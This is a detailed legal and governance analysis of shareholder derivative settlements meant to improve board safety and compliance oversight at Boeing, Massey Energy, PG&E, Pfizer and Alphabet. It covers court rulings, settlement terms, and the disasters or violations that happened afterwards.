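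The FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*, published in February 2024, describes a similar gap. The panel found a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior management and the rest of the company on safety culture. It reviewed more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and seven surveys, and conducted over 250 interviews, including one with a director. Congress ordered the review after the 737 MAX crashes. The panel started work ten months before the blowout and did not investigate it.

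#### Speak Up

Employees told the panel that they doubted Speak Up was anonymous. Many didn't know which reporting system to use, and they preferred to go to their managers. The panel could not confirm that managers recorded the concerns they received or followed them up consistently. A manager might also investigate a report from their own part of the company.

This weakens one of the settlement's main terms, which required the safety committee's reports to cover Speak Up submissions. A concern that an employee mentioned only to a manager might never become a submission.

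On 7 December 2023, four weeks before the accident, management reported to the safety committee that employees had filed fewer Speak Up reports in 2023 than in 2022. A director could not tell from the drop alone whether there were fewer problems or employees trusted the system less. The panel's interviews make the second explanation plausible.

Speak Up sometimes worked as intended. In one presentation, management told the committee about an employee's report of possible incorrect fasteners on the wing of a 777-9. But nothing in Zurn's opinion suggests that anyone drew the committee's attention to the accumulating reports about removals.

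#### The ombudsperson, pilots and pay

There is little evidence about the ombudsperson. The FAA's panel noted that Boeing set up the program in 2022, but none of the panel's 27 findings assesses it. Zurn mentions the program once and cites nothing the ombudsperson told the committee. The program might have helped if a member of the ODA unit (the employees who certify planes on the FAA's behalf) had raised the removal problem, but a mechanic outside that unit could not use it.

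The panel did look at how Boeing treated members of the unit. A reorganisation had made retaliation harder, but managers could still punish members through pay and furlough rankings. The directors had some warning of this. Management gave the safety committee the results of a 2022 survey of the unit's members and listed interference with members' work as a risk in the 2023 compliance report.

The panel also found that pilots' views did not directly or consistently inform the highest-level decisions at Boeing in which pilots took no part. This finding supports Walter Ryan's objection to the settlement, that the board needed to hear directly from a pilot.

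Boeing had also promised to keep considering safety when it set executives' pay. The panel calculated that product safety accounted for about 4% of the annual incentive award for 2022.

The FAA announced in its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024) that it agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations, including 44 addressed only to Boeing.

### Why the court dismissed the suit

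The reforms made the funds' case harder to argue than the shareholders' case in 2021. As Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) points out, the funds could not argue that Boeing lacked a reporting system, because Boeing was regularly using the structures the settlement required. Instead they argued that the directors had ignored dozens of red flags, and used 95 pages of their complaint to describe what management had told the board over three years.

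Zurn applied the ordinary test for demand futility, which required the funds to show that a majority of the board faced a substantial likelihood of liability for bad faith. She found that they had not. Some observers thought Boeing's history might count against it, and Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Faces Boeing Again in 'Repeat Offender' Suit* (2026) described the theory that a company that reforms after misconduct and then fails again should face stiffer liability.

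#### Business risk and legal risk

The ruling depends largely on the distinction between business risk and legal risk. Business risk is the chance that a lawful decision turns out badly, for example that newly hired workers make more mistakes. Legal risk is the chance that the company breaks the law. Delaware judges give directors wide discretion over business risk, because business decisions rarely have one right answer and tend to look worse in hindsight, but directors may not knowingly let the company break the law.

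Zurn treated the inexperienced workforce, the supplier defects and the rework as business risks. She cited a 2022 ruling in which the court observed that no Delaware case had imposed oversight liability solely for failing to monitor business risk.

Business risk and legal risk are hard to separate in a factory where the law governs how people do the work. Rework is a normal part of building airplanes, but doing it without a removal record breaks a procedure meant to keep the plane in line with its approved design. When directors hear that beginners are doing more and more rework, they are hearing about both risks. Zurn would presumably answer that the risk of lawbreaking remains general until someone tells the directors about actual violations.

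#### Removal records, stamping and unrelated warnings

Zurn rejected the claim about removal records because the funds did not show that the directors knew what the FAA's notices concerned. The claim required bad faith, and directors can't consciously ignore something they haven't heard. The directors therefore had one of their best defences where the board was least informed.

Stamping was a closer call because it was a compliance problem that the directors knew about and that was not improving. Zurn held that the directors had received reports of a risk that management was working on, rather than a warning that the board itself had to act.

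In *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, Yim, Cohen and colleagues contrast the Boeing ruling with *Brewer v. Turner*, the 2025 case about a bank's illegal overdraft fees. The bank's directors allegedly took a year and a half to end a known violation while they worked out how to replace the income. Boeing's directors had not chosen to let bad stamps continue for profit. Together, the two rulings suggest that directors are fairly safe if they try to stop a violation and fail, but not if they delay stopping it to keep the revenue.

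The directors had also heard about debris in airplanes, unapproved parts, poor control of tools and retaliation against members of the ODA unit, but the funds did not allege that any of these contributed to the blowout. Zurn concluded that the complaint contained "yellow flags" about general risks, often accompanied by management's response.

#### Production targets

The funds also alleged that the board had approved production targets Boeing could not meet safely or lawfully. They modelled this claim on a case against Massey Energy, a coal company whose chief executive allegedly broke mine safety law deliberately.

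Zurn found nothing comparable at Boeing. In December 2022 management rated staffing, quality, the supply chain and factory health as yellow or red risks to 737 production. In the same presentation, it delayed its target of 38 planes a month from the end of 2022 to the middle of 2023. *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (Larkin, Bookout and Bannon, 2026) credits the board with agreeing to slow production, but in Zurn's account management made that decision and told the board about it.

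#### What happened next

Zurn dismissed the case with prejudice, so the funds cannot file a better complaint. An appeal would go to the Delaware Supreme Court, but none had been reported by early December 2026. Zurn had recently been appointed to that court when she issued the ruling, and was sitting in the Court of Chancery as a visiting judge.

A separate federal suit accuses Boeing of misleading investors about its commitment to safety. In July 2026, an appeals court ruled that the suit could not continue as a class action in its current form, according to Reuters' *US appeals court decertifies Boeing class action stemming from MAX 9 blowout* (2026).

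### Did the reforms inform the board or protect it?

The dismissal is weak evidence that Boeing's oversight worked, because Zurn was testing for bad faith, and even gross negligence falls short of that standard. Directors who read every report and then made reckless decisions would still have a defence. Zurn did not have to decide whether a better board would have prevented the accident.

Lawyers who advise companies tend to blur the difference between oversight that avoids liability and oversight that works. Debevoise calls the opinion one of the most detailed descriptions of "adequate oversight" that a Delaware court has given. That is fair if "adequate" means enough to avoid liability, but copying Boeing's system on the assumption that a court had found it effective would be a mistake.

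#### The case that the board was well informed

Before the crashes, management had mostly given the board good news. By 2023 directors were hearing regularly about supplier defects, inexperienced workers and compliance plans that had failed. They put money into Spirit, and management delayed production increases when it thought the factory wasn't ready. Nelles, Traps and colleagues emphasise in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability* that reports about general risks may show that an oversight system is working. They represented Boeing in the case, but their point is reasonable.

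It is also unclear what the directors could have done with a warning about removal records. Management had already opened a review in June 2023, and a board that oversees more than 150,000 employees can't rewrite factory procedures. At best, they might have demanded a deadline or a temporary extra inspection, either of which could have prevented the accident, but only if the directors had acted by mid-September.

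#### The case that the reports shielded the directors

On the less favourable reading, the reforms produced a large volume of reports that seldom required directors to do anything, and that then protected them in court. Fuller reporting can shield directors in several ways:

- Regular reports make it very difficult to argue that the board had no system for monitoring safety.
- A problem presented together with management's plan looks as though someone is dealing with it, even if the previous plan failed.
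- The more warnings directors receive, the harder it is for shareholders to show that any one of them demanded action. Boeing's lawyers argued that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is", and Zurn agreed.

Law firms now recommend this kind of record to their clients. Debevoise notes that Boeing benefited from recording the diagnosis of each risk, the person responsible and the response. Wachtell Lipton (2026) calls a documented good-faith effort at oversight a "bulwark" against liability.

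This doesn't mean that Zurn should have ruled the other way. She was probably right to worry that the funds' theory would turn thorough reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty". If judges treated candid reports that way, directors would have a reason to ask for fewer of them, and boards might go back to hearing mostly good news.

But her ruling leaves directors with little legal reason to ask for more than regular reports and a plausible response from management. The stamping figures met that standard even though the problem did not improve for three years.

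It seems that the directors heard much more, as the favourable reading holds, but that they had to do little in response to the reports, as the critical one holds. The settlement did not require management to tell the committee when the same procedure kept failing. If it had set a fixed level of noncompliance at which the directors had to step in, "steady" would have been harder to accept. Such a threshold would also have given shareholders much better evidence if the directors did nothing, so a board is unlikely to adopt one voluntarily.

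## Earlier settlements at Massey Energy, PG&E and Pfizer

Before Boeing, Massey Energy and PG&E also had disasters after their shareholders had won better safety reporting for the board. Massey, a coal company, settled an oversight suit about mine safety in June 2008. Twenty-one months later, an explosion in one of its mines killed 29 people. In 2017, PG&E, a California utility, settled a suit about a gas pipeline explosion, and the following year its power lines started the deadliest wildfire in the state's history. The drug company Pfizer has had a better record since its settlement, though it is hard to say how much the settlement contributed.

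### Massey Energy

Massey was the sixth-largest coal producer in the United States. Don Blankenship, its chief executive from 2000 to 2010, ran it in what a senior colleague called an "autocratic" style. *In re Massey Energy Company Derivative and Class Action Litigation* (Strine, 2011) gives the fullest account of the company and its board. Strine, who later wrote the Blue Bell ruling, writes that Blankenship thought he knew more about keeping miners safe than the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), the federal agency that inspects mines.

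In 2005 Blankenship told the heads of Massey's underground mines to ignore anyone who asked them to do anything except "run coal". His examples of such work included building overcasts, which help to ventilate a mine. A few days later he wrote again to say he had not meant to put profits ahead of safety. In 2006 a fire at Massey's Aracoma mine killed two miners, and the company later pleaded guilty to ten criminal charges, nine of them for wilful safety violations. In 2007 a jury awarded $2 million to a former Massey safety inspector who said the company had fired him for reporting violations to MSHA.

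That July, the Manville Personal Injury Settlement Trust, which compensates people harmed by asbestos and owned Massey shares, brought a derivative suit in a West Virginia state court. It alleged that Massey's directors and officers had failed to make sure the company obeyed mine safety and environmental law. The parties signed a stipulation on 20 May 2008, and the judge approved it the next month.

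#### What the board had to set up

Massey released its claims in return for governance terms, according to the Supreme Court of Appeals of West Virginia's *Manville Personal Injury Settlement Trust v. Don L. Blankenship* (2013). The terms were to last five years, and the trial court kept jurisdiction to enforce them. Massey had to appoint one vice president for safety practices and another for environmental practices, and publish a yearly report to shareholders on corporate responsibility, according to the trust's lawyers at Motley Rice (2008).

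Most of the new work fell to the board's Safety, Environmental and Public Policy Committee. Massey Energy's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2009) lists its duties, which included:

- reporting to the full board every quarter on compliance with safety and environmental rules
- setting goals for better counting and reporting of accidents, complaints and near misses that could have caused serious injury
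- recommending numerical targets for reducing violations, accidents and near misses
- hiring independent auditors at least once every two years to review safety and environmental compliance, and reporting their findings to the board
- consulting the new vice presidents about a confidential way for employees and others to report possible lawbreaking.

Massey's committee existed before the settlement and had met five times in 2007, although Strine writes that the settlement required the company to form a new one. Its duties had been only general, such as reviewing policies and trends. As at Boeing, the shareholders won a requirement that an existing committee collect and pass on specific information.

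On paper, some of these terms were better than the ones Boeing's shareholders won 13 years later. Massey's board was to receive safety reports every quarter instead of every six months. It would have learned of danger from reports of near misses, before anyone died. Outside auditors offered the board a source of information that management did not fully control. Numerical targets would have let directors see whether a plan was working, while Boeing's board had no such target for bad stamping.

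But the terms had weaknesses. Only a majority of the committee had to be independent, and Massey's president was a member. The committee could recommend targets, but the board did not have to adopt them. The auditors had up to two years to do their first review, and the explosion came before that deadline, so Massey could have been complying at the time even if no auditor had reported. Accident and near-miss figures had to come from the mines, where managers had reasons to keep them low.

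#### The explosion at Upper Big Branch

The explosion at Massey's Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia on 5 April 2010 was the deadliest American mining accident in 40 years. MSHA concluded that a coal-cutting machine had probably ignited methane by striking sandstone, and that the burning methane set off a much larger explosion of coal dust.

Coal mines have well-established defences against explosions. Ventilation carries methane away, water sprays put out small flames, and workers spread crushed limestone, known as rock dust, to stop coal dust from igniting. A year after the accident, an independent panel published its report to the state's governor (McAteer, Beall and colleagues, *Upper Big Branch*, 2011). According to Strine's summary, the panel found that all three defences had failed and that the explosion was preventable.

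The ventilation and rock dust failures had left a long trail in the regulators' records:

- Inspectors cited the mine in every month of 2009 for not following its ventilation plan.
- They also cited it for rock dust violations in each of the 15 months before the explosion. One two-person crew spread rock dust for the whole mine, part-time and with faulty equipment.
- In 2009 MSHA issued 48 orders withdrawing miners from parts of the mine because of repeated serious violations, a rate nearly 19 times the national average.

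After the explosion, about 79% of the 1,803 dust samples that MSHA took from the mine failed to meet federal rules.

Management also hid problems. The Department of Labor, which includes MSHA, reported that Massey and its subsidiary had given advance notice of inspections and intimidated miners. They recorded hazards in an internal production book but left them out of the official one. The operator also failed to report several injuries to MSHA.

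This sort of concealment can make a reporting line fail even if nobody lies to the board. If a foreman leaves a hazard out of the official book, the safety vice president may unknowingly pass on a figure that is too low, and the committee may repeat it to the other directors. An auditor who announces the visit in advance and reads only the official book might miss the hazard too.

#### Why the directors did not act

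Concealment does not excuse the board, because the citations were not secret and their number rose every year from 2005 to 2009. In 2009 Massey received a record 10,653 citations and orders for safety violations.

The directors attributed the increase to MSHA becoming stricter with every coal company, citing the minutes of a February 2009 board meeting. They were probably partly right. Massey's violations per day of inspection were slightly above the industry average in 2008 and slightly below it in 2009, and the independent directors said they had found such figures encouraging. Bobby Inman, the lead independent director, also shared Blankenship's view that MSHA favoured unions and was targeting Massey's non-union mines.

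So the directors knew of a growing number of violations but had a reason to discount it. The company-wide average was also the wrong figure to rely on, since it could look ordinary while one mine was extremely dangerous. Massey's directors had totals and averages but needed someone to pick out the worst mine, whereas at Boeing nobody seems to have added up the repeated failures of a single procedure.

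According to Strine, the board took steps to comply with the settlement and commissioned a "Hazard Elimination Program" to find and deal with problem areas, but it aimed none of these efforts at Blankenship or other top managers. Strine thought the shareholders had evidence that the independent directors had merely "go[ne] through the motions". He also said that directors of a company with a record of lawbreaking cannot "take comfort in the appearance of compliance motion" at the start of a case if they know that violations are continuing.

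Shareholders had asked Strine to block Massey's sale to a competitor, Alpha Natural Resources, and he had to decide within days. He was not ruling on whether the directors were liable. He thought the shareholders' oversight claims would probably survive a motion to dismiss, but that proving what each director had known and intended would be much harder.

The Massey settlement may still have improved safety at other mines, and nobody knows how many accidents there would have been without it. It had also been in force for less than two years when the explosion happened. But better reporting to the board was probably not what Massey needed most. The directors could see many violations and already had the power to replace Blankenship, the chief executive, but they did not force him out until December 2010, several months after the explosion. In 2015 a federal jury convicted him of conspiring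 to violate mine safety standards, a misdemeanour.

#### Three failed attempts at enforcement

The Massey settlement is also a useful test of retained jurisdiction, because shareholders went to court to enforce it.

The first complaint came before the explosion. Vernon Mercier, a shareholder with a separate derivative suit in federal court, alleged among other things that the directors were not complying with the settlement. The judge dismissed the suit in 2009. Cravath, a law firm that defended the directors, says the judge held that the settlement barred Mercier's claims and that, to the extent it didn't, Mercier had not met the demand futility rule.

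Eleven days after the explosion, the Manville trust asked the West Virginia court to hold the directors and officers in contempt. It complained that Massey's annual corporate responsibility report contained nothing on compliance with worker safety rules, according to the West Virginia Record's *Supreme Court rules against Massey shareholders in contempt proceeding*. The trust argued that this omission was a sign of much wider violations of the settlement, and asked for discovery. It had good reason to start with the annual report, which was public and could be checked by an outsider, unlike the quarterly reports to the board.

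The court ordered the directors and officers to respond, but it had not ruled when Massey agreed in January 2011 to sell itself to Alpha for more than $7 billion. The trust and two other investors filed another contempt petition on 31 May, the day before the sale closed. By the time the judge ruled that September, the three investors no longer owned Massey shares. Under Delaware law, a shareholder who loses their shares in a merger generally loses the right to sue on the company's behalf. The judge dismissed both petitions, and the Supreme Court of Appeals of West Virginia upheld the decision in 2013. No court decided whether the directors had broken the terms.

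The sale also ended the reforms about two years early. The stipulation bound Massey's successors, but it allowed the company to drop any reform that conflicted with a charter amendment approved by its shareholders. After the merger, Massey had one shareholder, Alpha, and one director. Alpha had the charter amended so that Massey's mines would follow Alpha's safety and environmental programs, and the director, on legal advice, decided that several of the settlement's policies conflicted with the amendment.

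This may not have harmed the miners, because Alpha had a good reputation for safety. But the miners had no say in it. The stipulation gave no rights to anyone outside the settlement, so the people it was most likely to protect could not enforce it.

Davis (2013) dissented angrily in *Manville Personal Injury Settlement Fund v. Don L. Blankenship, et al. (Separate)*. She thought the court should have delayed the merger until the trial judge had ruled on the first contempt petition, and called the harm "irreversible". The majority had a reasonable legal answer, since the claim belonged to Massey, which Alpha now owned. Alpha could still have sued the former directors, but it had little reason to spend money proving that the company it had just bought had broken the law, as that might have helped others who were suing Massey. In 2017 the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the remaining shareholder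 claims too, again because of the merger (*In re Massey Energy Co. Derivative & Class Action Litigation*).

Better drafting could have avoided some of this. For example, the parties could have left out the charter exception or let an outside monitor go back to the judge. A monitor's right to enforce the terms would not have depended on owning shares.

### PG&E

In September 2010, a PG&E gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, a suburb of San Francisco. The explosion and fire killed eight people, injured dozens and destroyed or damaged several dozen homes. Fines and settlements cost PG&E more than $2.2 billion, according to Courthouse News.

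Shareholders brought derivative suits in a California state court, accusing PG&E's directors and officers of mismanagement. The parties signed a stipulation on 10 March 2017, as a later filing in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California records. Insurers were to pay $90 million and PG&E would spend another $32 million on safety. The company also had to:

- establish independent committees to oversee safety and its nuclear operations
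- invest in laser-based technology for detecting gas leaks
- give more protection against retaliation to employees who reported safety violations.

The PG&E suits were derivative, so the $90 million belonged to the company. Courthouse News, however, called the case a class action and wrote that the money would go to shareholders. The shareholders' lawyers, at CPM (2017), also described the deal as providing cash to shareholders.

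The safety spending came to only about 1.5% of what PG&E paid in fines and settlements over the explosion, and regulators were demanding changes to the pipelines anyway. But a spending commitment is easier to verify than a promise of better oversight, because a judge can ask for receipts for the spending.

PG&E also had to keep reporting to the court, according to CPM's *In re PG&E Derivative Litigation (San Bruno Gas Explosion)*. Boeing's settlement had no such requirement. PG&E's criminal case over the pipeline added a second check, an outside monitor. The Department of Justice set the monitor's goals, which were mainly to see that PG&E kept its gas transmission pipelines safe, tested them properly, and ran effective ethics, compliance and safety incentive programs.

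#### The wildfires

In October 2017, seven months after the stipulation, wildfires broke out across PG&E's territory in Northern California. More followed in November 2018, including the Camp Fire, which started at one of PG&E's high-voltage lines, killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise. PG&E later pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over that fire.

There is some reason to think that reforms designed after a gas explosion left the board uninformed about power lines. Laser leak detectors cannot detect a worn hook on a transmission tower or a tree leaning towards a wire, and the monitor also focused mainly on gas pipelines. When a company has paid billions of dollars for one kind of accident, its directors and regulators naturally concentrate on preventing another of the same kind.

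However, not all the terms were about gas. The safety committee could presumably ask about any part of the business, and a power-line worker needs protection from retaliation as much as a pipeline worker does. If the directors heard too little about wildfire risk, the cause may have been how they used the committee, not the scope of the settlement.

The lawsuits that followed the fires do not establish what PG&E's managers had told its directors. In one case, investors alleged that PG&E had concealed defects in its wildfire safety practices, including its electrical equipment and its control of vegetation. Reuters reported in January 2026 that the company had agreed to pay $100 million to resolve their claims, and a judge gave the deal preliminary approval the next month. But that case concerned what PG&E told investors, and no published opinion describes PG&E's board papers the way Zurn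 describes Boeing's.

Timing makes it even harder to judge the settlement. The 2017 fires came too soon for new committees to have changed much. The Camp Fire is a fairer test, but it started only 20 months after the stipulation, and a utility needs years to inspect and replace old transmission lines. The fires show at most that the settlement did not lead PG&E to deal with its other major hazard in time.

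A settlement could require the safety committee to review every way the company could kill people, and to explain each year why it ranked them as it did. That could make the board less likely to focus too much on preventing a repeat of the last accident. With such a requirement, PG&E could have maintained its spending on gas leaks without letting gas dominate the board's attention.

#### Who owned the next claim

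A shareholder had already brought a derivative suit over the fires when PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019. The bankruptcy plan gave the company's claims against its former directors and officers to a trust for fire victims. In January 2021 the court replaced the shareholder with the trust as plaintiff, according to *Trotter v. Earley et al* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2021).

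The trust settled for $117 million, paid from a $200 million insurance policy, NBC Bay Area reported. Unusually for an oversight claim, the proceeds went to people the company had hurt. The trustee said she hoped the new leadership would put safety at the centre of the business. But a trust that exists to compensate victims has less reason than a long-term shareholder to give up money for governance terms.

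At both Massey and PG&E, the claim passed to a new owner after the second disaster. A company in serious trouble is unusually likely to be sold or go bankrupt, so this is a predictable weakness in any arrangement that depends on shareholders to enforce it.

### Pfizer

In September 2009, Pfizer agreed to pay $2.3 billion to resolve criminal and civil claims that it had illegally promoted several drugs, including the painkiller Bextra. Doctors in the United States may prescribe a drug for uses that the Food and Drug Administration has not approved, but companies generally may not market it for those uses. In each of its earlier settlements with the government over drug marketing, Pfizer had promised to monitor its compliance.

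Those promises helped the shareholders who then sued. They argued that the earlier settlements, and the reports those settlements required, had put the directors on notice. Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, let the main claims proceed in 2010. He thought it reasonable to infer that the directors had deliberately disregarded the warnings, because the alleged misconduct was so widespread and had continued after the board formally promised to prevent it.

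The parties settled before trial. The directors' insurers paid $75 million, and after lawyers' fees the money was to fund a new Regulatory and Compliance Committee of Pfizer's board for at least five years. The committee would oversee how Pfizer marketed its drugs and complied with health care law, and review whether Pfizer's sales pay encouraged staff to break the rules.

When Rakoff approved the settlement in 2011, he valued the committee as a much better way to detect and correct the kind of misconduct that had cost Pfizer so much. The settlement was unusual because it set aside money for the committee. A committee with its own budget can hire lawyers and investigators without asking the managers it is supposed to check. Massey's committee could also hire consultants, but it had no fund of its own. Boeing's insurers paid more than three times as much as Pfizer's, but the money went into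 the company's general funds.

Pfizer still listed the committee among the board's standing committees in 2024, about eight years after the company became free to abolish it. By then it dealt with regulatory and compliance risks across the business as well as marketing.

Pfizer has not paid a penalty comparable to the 2009 one for its own later marketing, but this is weak evidence that the committee worked. A separate five-year agreement with the Department of Health and Human Services also imposed compliance duties starting in 2009, and its effects are hard to separate from the committee's. Prosecutors also began to bring fewer large cases over the promotion of drugs for unapproved uses, partly because a federal appeals court ruled in 2012 that the First Amendment protects some truthful promotion of this kind.

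The committee did not prevent all further legal trouble at Pfizer. In 2018 the company paid nearly $24 million, without admitting liability, to resolve government claims that it had paid illegal kickbacks by using a charity to cover Medicare patients' share of the cost of its drugs. Some of the alleged conduct took place in 2015 and 2016, during the committee's required term. As with the wildfires at PG&E, this was a different problem from the one that had led to the shareholder settlement, but the committee's remit was broad enough to cover it.

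There seems to be no public account of what the committee heard, about the charity or anything else. The best evidence in the committee's favour is that the directors kept it when they no longer had to. This suggests that they found it useful, or at least that they did not want to explain to shareholders why they were closing it.

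## Alphabet's settlements of 2020 and 2025

Alphabet, the parent company of Google, settled large derivative suits in 2020 and 2025. The first was about executives accused of sexual misconduct, and the second was about Google's antitrust violations. Neither concerned product safety, but the 2025 settlement changed the board of a company that develops advanced AI, including the Gemini models. The judge in that case also pressed Alphabet to explain how much of what it was promising was already in place.

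### The 2020 settlement over sexual misconduct

Shareholders sued Alphabet's directors and officers over multi-million-dollar severance awards to male executives accused of assaulting female employees, according to the Santa Clara County Superior Court's *Order After Hearing on October 22, 2020* (2020). Under Cohen Milstein's *Stipulation and Agreement of Settlement* (2020), Alphabet committed $310 million over ten years to diversity, equity and inclusion, and set up an advisory council on the subject.

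Alphabet's commitment to spend a minimum amount could have lasted until 2030, but it would end once the company had spent that amount. Boris Feldman, a lawyer for Alphabet, said in July 2025 that the company had spent nearly the full amount in half the time, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Transcript of Proceedings* (2025).

Feldman also said that other companies had copied the advisory council, though it is unclear whether Alphabet's own council still meets. In February 2025 Google dropped its targets for hiring more people from under-represented groups, so it was retreating from related policies even as it met the spending term. The *Leadership Development, Inclusion and Compensation Committee* of Alphabet's board still oversees inclusion and the workplace environment under its charter.

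The total is also a poor measure of results, since Alphabet could spend all $310 million without making it any safer for an employee to report an executive.

### The antitrust suit

Pension funds for Detroit's police and firefighters and for employees of Bucks County, Pennsylvania, sued Alphabet's directors and officers in federal court in California on 3 December 2021. They alleged that the board had failed for more than a decade to deal with the risk that Google was breaking antitrust law in search, digital advertising and its app store. By the time the funds settled, Google had lost court cases over all three.

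In April 2022 the court put the derivative suit on hold while the antitrust cases went ahead, and it was still on hold when the parties settled. No judge ruled on a motion to dismiss, and Alphabet maintained that the funds could not meet the demand futility rule.

Alphabet gave the funds' lawyers, Scott+Scott, board papers, 133,000 documents that Google had produced for the Texas attorney general, and nearly 53,000 pages of trial exhibits. After three full-day mediations, the two sides agreed on the reforms in March 2025, then negotiated the lawyers' fee. They signed Scott+Scott's *Joint Stipulation and Agreement of Settlement* (2025) on 30 May.

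Alphabet promised to spend $500 million of its own money on compliance. It received no money from the settlement, and insurance was to help pay only the lawyers' fee. News reports usually call this a $500 million settlement, which makes it sound more than twice as large as Boeing's, although Boeing received $237.5 million from insurers, before the lawyers' fee.

### What Alphabet agreed to in 2025

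The settlement received final approval on 30 September 2025. Alphabet had 12 months from that date to put the terms in place. Most of them last at least four years, so Alphabet can drop those in the autumn of 2029.

#### The Risk and Compliance Committee

Under the stipulation, Alphabet's board had to split its Audit and Compliance Committee, which dealt with the company's accounts and legal risks, in two. The Audit Committee kept the accounts, and a new Risk and Compliance Committee took over regulatory and compliance matters.

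The new committee must receive "periodic updates" on the company's main risks and on its compliance improvements. The stipulation sets no frequency for these updates and names no executive to provide them. Scott+Scott nevertheless told the judge, in its motion for final approval, that the committee would have "direct reporting lines" from Alphabet's most senior compliance officials. Boeing's settlement was much stricter and specified who had to report, on which subjects and at least how often.

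By the end of March 2027, 18 months after final approval, the committee must receive an update on how Alphabet is carrying out the terms. This is the only deadline. The committee may ask for more updates, but Alphabet doesn't have to send any of these updates, including the required one, to the court or to shareholders.

#### The two management committees

Below the board, Alphabet must maintain two committees of executives:

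- The Trust and Compliance Council includes several senior vice presidents who report directly to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. It meets at least quarterly, discusses risks rated high or critical, and assists the board committee.
- The Trust and Compliance Steering Committee consists of vice presidents from across the company. It meets at least six times a year and passes recommendations and problems up to the council.

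The board committee consists of independent directors and answers to the board, while the members of the council report to Pichai. Some press reports confused the two and stated that the committee would report to Pichai, which would have defeated its purpose, since directors are supposed to oversee the chief executive.

These layers can delay a warning. Suppose a product team discovers a legal problem just after the steering committee has met. If everyone waits for the next scheduled meeting, the problem could take two months to reach the steering committee, three more to reach the council and another three to reach the directors, assuming they also meet quarterly. An executive could raise it sooner, and the stipulation allows others to report directly to the board committee, but it doesn't require anyone to do so.

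The executives on the council can also soften a warning before directors hear it. Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) lists Kent Walker, the company's chief legal officer, as one of the council's chairs. Walker oversees compliance but has also led Google's public case on competition policy since 2006. Someone in that position knows the antitrust risks well but may find it hard to tell directors that the company's critics are right. Alphabet did not agree to appoint anyone like Boeing's ombudsperson, who can take a concern to directors even if management objects.

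#### The compliance program and chat messages

The longest part of the stipulation describes a central compliance program that Alphabet calls RegReady, short for regulatory readiness. Previously, each product unit, such as YouTube, handled much of its own compliance. The program has to include risk assessments, training, an anonymous reporting channel, and tests of whether the company's controls work. Much of this applies only "as necessary and appropriate", which gives management a lot of discretion.

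Alphabet must also keep records in a central place to show that it is carrying out the settlement. These records give a shareholder who suspects a breach something specific to request.

Another term deals with Google Chat, the company's internal messaging service. Google used to delete messages after 24 hours unless the employee chose to keep them. One federal court sanctioned the company for this, and others criticised it. Alphabet must now automatically preserve the messages of any employee under a legal hold, an instruction to keep evidence for a lawsuit or investigation.

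Scott+Scott argued that this would guarantee a record of whistleblowers' reports and other compliance concerns. But Alphabet has to preserve messages only from the date of the hold. An engineer's warning to a manager about a new product could still disappear if it was sent before anyone expected a lawsuit, so the term helps lawyers reconstruct events more than it helps directors learn of problems in time.

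#### Spending, and changing the terms

Alphabet must spend at least $500 million on its "global compliance efforts" within ten years. As with the 2020 commitment, the obligation ends once the company has spent the money.

The board may also change some of the terms by itself, including those on the new committee and the compliance program. It may do so only if it decides in good faith, with advice from outside lawyers, that a term is against the company's best interests. It must then record its reasons, keep the change narrow and consistent with the settlement's purposes, and give the funds' lawyers 30 days' notice.

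| Term | In place before the parties settled? | Minimum duration | Can the board change it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk and Compliance Committee | No | 4 years | Yes, with notice |
| Central compliance program | Partly, from about 2022 | 4 years | Yes, with notice |
| Management council and steering committee | Yes, though only after the funds sued | 4 years | No |
| Chat preservation | Yes, though only after the funds sued | 4 years | No |
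| $500 million | Already spending on compliance, with no required minimum | Up to 10 years, or until Alphabet has spent it | No |

The board committee was the only wholly new structure and the one the judge valued most. It is among the terms that Alphabet's directors can change without her approval.

### Judge Lin's questions

Federal judges usually approve a derivative settlement in two stages. In the first, the judge decides whether the deal is good enough to put to shareholders. Nobody was opposing this one, but Judge Rita Lin did not simply accept the parties' description of it.

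In June, Lin pointed out in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Requesting Supplemental Briefing* (2025) that Alphabet had promised to spend a total of $500 million, not an additional $500 million. She asked how much it had expected to spend anyway, which reforms it had already adopted, whether it had already changed its chat policy, and how the reforms addressed the funds' main allegation. The hearing followed on 8 July.

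#### Was the $500 million new money?

Alphabet answered in *Defendants' Response to Order Requesting Supplemental Briefing* (2025) that it did not track all of its compliance spending centrally and could not give a precise figure. Lin told Feldman that this had set off "a lot of alarm bells". She found it hard to believe that a company would promise $500 million without a reasonable estimate of what it already spent. She said that if she had given her teenage son a $20 allowance for ten years, he would not think much of a guaranteed minimum of $15.

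Feldman then gave the closest measure Alphabet had, which was its spending on RegReady:

- $11 million in 2022
- $40 million in 2023
- $78 million in 2024.

$500 million spread evenly over ten years is $50 million a year, about a third less than Alphabet spent on RegReady in 2024. If the company kept spending at the 2024 rate, it would reach $500 million in about six and a half years and $780 million in ten.

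Scott+Scott later described the commitment as nearly four times what Alphabet had spent on regulatory readiness over the previous three years. That spending totaled $129 million, so the arithmetic is correct. But the comparison is between ten years of spending and three, and one of those three was the year the program started.

Feldman's first point in reply was that the RegReady figures left out much of what Alphabet spent on compliance, such as the work of employees who deal with money-laundering rules for Google Pay. This explains why Alphabet struggled to answer the question, but it makes the promise look weaker. The stipulation lets Alphabet count spending on its global compliance efforts in general and design its own tracking system. If the company can count work that the RegReady figures omit, it was already spending even more on the kinds of things it promised to fund.

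He also said that the $500 million was meant to launch the reforms. He expected Alphabet to spend it in much less than ten years, as it had with the $310 million, but would not promise this. Faster spending would give the reforms more money early on. It would also release Alphabet from the commitment sooner.

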